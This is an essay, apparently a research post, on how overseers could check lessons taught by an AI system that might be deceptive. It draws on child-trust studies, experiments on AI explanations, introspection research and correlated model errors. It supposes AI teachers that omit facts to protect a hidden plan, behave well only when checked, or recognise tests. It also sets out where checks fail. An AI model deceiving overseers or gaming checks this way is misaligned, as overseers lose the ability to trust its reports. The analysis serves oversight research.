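An honest AI teacher, one trained for approval, and a deceptive one could all give the same lesson, but their mistakes or omissions would fall in different places. An honest teacher's mistakes can turn up anywhere, so random checks will find some of them. Training for approval tends to leave mistakes where learners can't notice them. A deceptive teacher would leave things out where that protected its plan, and it might leave nothing out while anyone was checking.

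### Whom children trust

Young children also depend on teachers they can't check, and psychologists have studied how they decide whom to believe. In *Trust in Testimony*, three- and four-year-olds heard one person name familiar objects correctly and another name them wrongly, and then could learn the names of new objects from either person. Children who consistently identified the reliable person then trusted that person about the new names.

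In *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants*, Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues (2007) showed children films of two women naming four familiar objects, and varied how often each woman was wrong. For example, one woman called a brush a brush and the other called it a plate. The women then gave different made-up names to objects the children didn't know, such as a rubber squeegee, and the experimenter asked the children which name was right. The table shows whether each age group reliably favoured the more accurate woman.

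| Accuracy of the two women | 3-year-olds | 4-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | yes | yes |
| 100% and 25% | yes | yes |
| 75% and 0% | no | yes |
| 75% and 25% | no | yes |

The three-year-olds seem to have distrusted anyone who made a single mistake, while the four-year-olds kept track of how often each woman was wrong. The older children's method is better for judging ordinary teachers. But an overseer who used it would keep trusting a system that misled them in one lesson out of a thousand, even if the system's plan depended only on that lesson.

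Younger children find it hard to stop believing what people tell them. In *Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony*, an experimenter repeatedly misled three-year-olds about where a sticker was. Children who saw her mark the wrong place with an arrow soon learned to look in the other place, but those who heard her name the wrong place kept believing her.

Children develop other defences as they grow. Clément et al. found that most four-year-olds ignored even a reliable informant who contradicted what they had seen. *Hai||om children mistrust, but do not deceive, peers with opposing self-interests* reports that children begin to mistrust people whose interests conflict with theirs, such as opponents in a game, from about the age of five.

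These defences mostly depend on prior knowledge that an overseer may not have. The children in Pasquini and colleagues' study could tell who was wrong because they already knew what a brush was. Bernard, Depierreux and Mascaro (2026), in *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption*, examined what children do without such knowledge. In their first study, 225 children aged about 4 to 11 met two puppets. One said things like "a dibleur is a dibleur", which is true but useless, and the other said things like "a dibleur is a bird", which the children could not check. Even the four-year-olds preferred to ask and believe the second puppet. Children in a control group, who heard the second puppet say things that were clearly false, shifted their trust to the first.

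Preferring the more informative puppet is sensible, because a teacher can't teach anything without risking being wrong. But the same preference would lead a learner to trust any system that gave long, detailed lessons on something nobody else understood. The study didn't test adults, who may be more careful.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested adults with explanations from AI systems in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave 125 people eight problems each from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of which were wrong. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow the subject, but they mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves. They earned more if they judged the answers correctly. Each of five groups saw something different alongside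 the answers.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is correct. Their results for full reasoning are slightly better than this suggests, because it led people to accept more right answers and no more wrong ones, though it didn't help them catch errors. People did best when they saw arguments on both sides, but each figure comes from only about 100 judgements, so a fall of 7 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

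People judged the model's answers less accurately when they said its reasoning had helped them understand how it reached those answers. In those cases they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% accepted and 67% judged correctly when they said the reasoning hadn't helped.

The type of task also matters. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) first gave 27 people visual puzzles with a missing panel to work out. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37% to 50%. Adding an explanation left accuracy about the same, at 49%, but made them more confident.

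In another of their experiments, people answered verbal logic questions from an American law school entrance test with help from an AI that was wrong 40% of the time. Those who saw only the AI's answers corrected 27.5% of its mistakes. Those who also read its explanations corrected 47.5%, which is better but still less than half. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports a worse result for people with no experience of AI. When they had chosen correctly and the AI disagreed, written explanations led them to switch to the wrong answer 73.3% of the time.

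Explanations may help most when people can compare them with something else. A reader can check a verbal argument against the wording of the question. Some participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) said they spotted the AI's errors because its explanation didn't match the evidence they had been shown. An overseer who is still learning the concept may have nothing to compare the explanation with.

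Having two systems argue against each other might give such an overseer more evidence. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) suggests that someone who can't follow a dispute may still notice that one side answers every objection and the other doesn't. He warns that a skilled debater can give the same impression through polish alone, and language models are very polished.

### Questioning a model while changing it

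Kim and colleagues concede that teaching by conversation may miss deception, and argue that people should start now, while most models are still cooperative. But they think these conversations could also help with a model that might be deceptive, because a long conversation gives the model many chances to contradict itself. They also propose altering the model's internals during the conversation, which would give researchers something to check its explanations against.

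This assumes that models can tell what researchers have done to them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tests this assumption. The researchers recorded a model's internal activity while asking it about a particular word, and subtracted its average activity for other words. They then added the resulting pattern to the model's activity during a different conversation. The model sometimes noticed the injected concept.

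Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that the model might only have noticed that something was odd. They added a condition that used the prompt to push the model towards a concept, without changing its internals. Four open models often reported the prompt's influence as tampering, even when instructed to distinguish the two. Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude models used in the original work.

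A model may also hold more information about a change than it reports. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that an open model's middle layers contained information about which concept researchers had injected earlier, but that this signal weakened in the final layers. So an overseer can't infer from a wrong answer during "surgery" that the model is lying, or from a vague answer that it has no information.

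Intervening on the system gives better evidence than talking to it. Suppose researchers switch off a part of the chip-managing system and its predictions get worse only for hot chips. They have learned that heat matters, whatever the system says, and can reject any explanation it offers that ignores heat. But they can't confirm that an explanation is complete, because that would require the concept they are trying to learn.

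### Checks on an untrusted teacher

Kepler and Maxwell also learned from something they didn't understand, but nature couldn't adapt to them. In a 1950 passage quoted in *Norbert Wiener's Animal/Machine*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener asked whether the scientist's opponent is a force that actively opposes order or merely the absence of order. Kepler had the second kind of opponent. Mars didn't change its path when he settled on a circle, so he could still find the error of 8 minutes of arc. An AI system might learn what its overseers check and be accurate only on those things. A check is therefore more useful if the system can't predict or influence it.

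Goldman thinks a track record may be a novice's best evidence about an expert. In 2000, only an expert could say whether there would be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. An astronomer who repeatedly gets predictions like this right must know something, and people can discover this without learning astronomy.

Goldman limits this method to statements the novice understands. Overseers can check "this program will corrupt the data", but they can check "this program causes strain" only through effects they already recognise. The method also fails if the system controls the instruments, as in the vault example, or if the first wrong prediction is disastrous.

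Tests can also miss rare exceptions. If a system's lessons are wrong about one case in 10,000, 300 randomly chosen tests have about a 3% chance of including such a case. The chance may be even lower if the system can recognise a test.

An overseer could learn the concept from several independently trained systems and check whether they agree. Their agreement is weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose half of all plans are dangerous, and a system labels 90% of the safe plans and 30% of the dangerous ones as safe. A plan it labels safe then has a 75% chance of being safe. If a second system with the same accuracy and independent errors also labels the plan safe, the chance rises to 90%, but it stays at 75% if the second system always copies the first.

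Goldman makes this point with a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The philosopher Zach Barnett similarly argues that when we could have predicted with certainty that several people would agree, their shared opinion is worth no more than the opinion of one of them. Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle isn't always true. For example, a follower who chose the guru carefully might add some evidence, but this wouldn't apply to two models that agree because they learned from the same text.

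Current models' errors are far from independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but voting gave no way to identify which one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models, against roughly 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

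If *n* estimates have errors with correlation *r*, averaging them is about as good as averaging

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), answers from different small models had a correlation of 0.591, so 30 of them were worth only about 1.65 independent answers. The problem may get worse as models improve, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors, as do models from the same developer.

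People can also overlook this kind of dependence. Gelpí, Otsubo and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Sensitivity to Shared Information and Personal Experience*, found that four- and five-year-olds trusted a majority just as much when all its members had seen the same single piece of evidence. Adults usually do better when the sources are obvious, but sometimes make the same mistake when they aren't. Disagreement is more useful to an overseer than agreement. If one system's lessons mention heat and another's don't, at least one set is wrong or incomplete, and the overseer knows what to check.

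Researchers found AlphaZero's chess concepts by analysing its internal activity, without the system's help, so AlphaZero did not select what they learned. This approach can work even when a model conceals information. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes a model that encoded its user's gender but would not disclose it, and the information was recovered from the model's internals.

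But gender is a familiar concept with a name. Researchers who extract an unfamiliar one still have to work out what it means, as in the chess study. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) surveys methods that use language models to put internal activity into words, but the overseer then has to check the language model's explanations too. Extraction also fails if the system stores the concept in a form the method can't detect, or if researchers extract a harmless concept and miss the one the system's plan depends on.

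The best check would be an expert who understood strain before the system taught anyone about it. If the concept is new, there may be no such expert, and those who learned it from the system are in the same position as the guru's followers. Employers' interests may also affect experts' judgments. Goldman cites a finding that 38% of studies of new cancer drugs sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. So it might be a bad idea for the company selling an AI system to employ all the people qualified to criticise it.

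Overseers could create such experts by having them treat the system's lessons as hints and run their own experiments. Engineers who know that alternating writes can damage a chip could buy chips elsewhere, measure them with their own instruments, and vary the voltage, age and temperature. They would soon discover that heat makes strain worse. This takes longer than attending lessons, and it works only if the engineers vary whatever the lessons left out.
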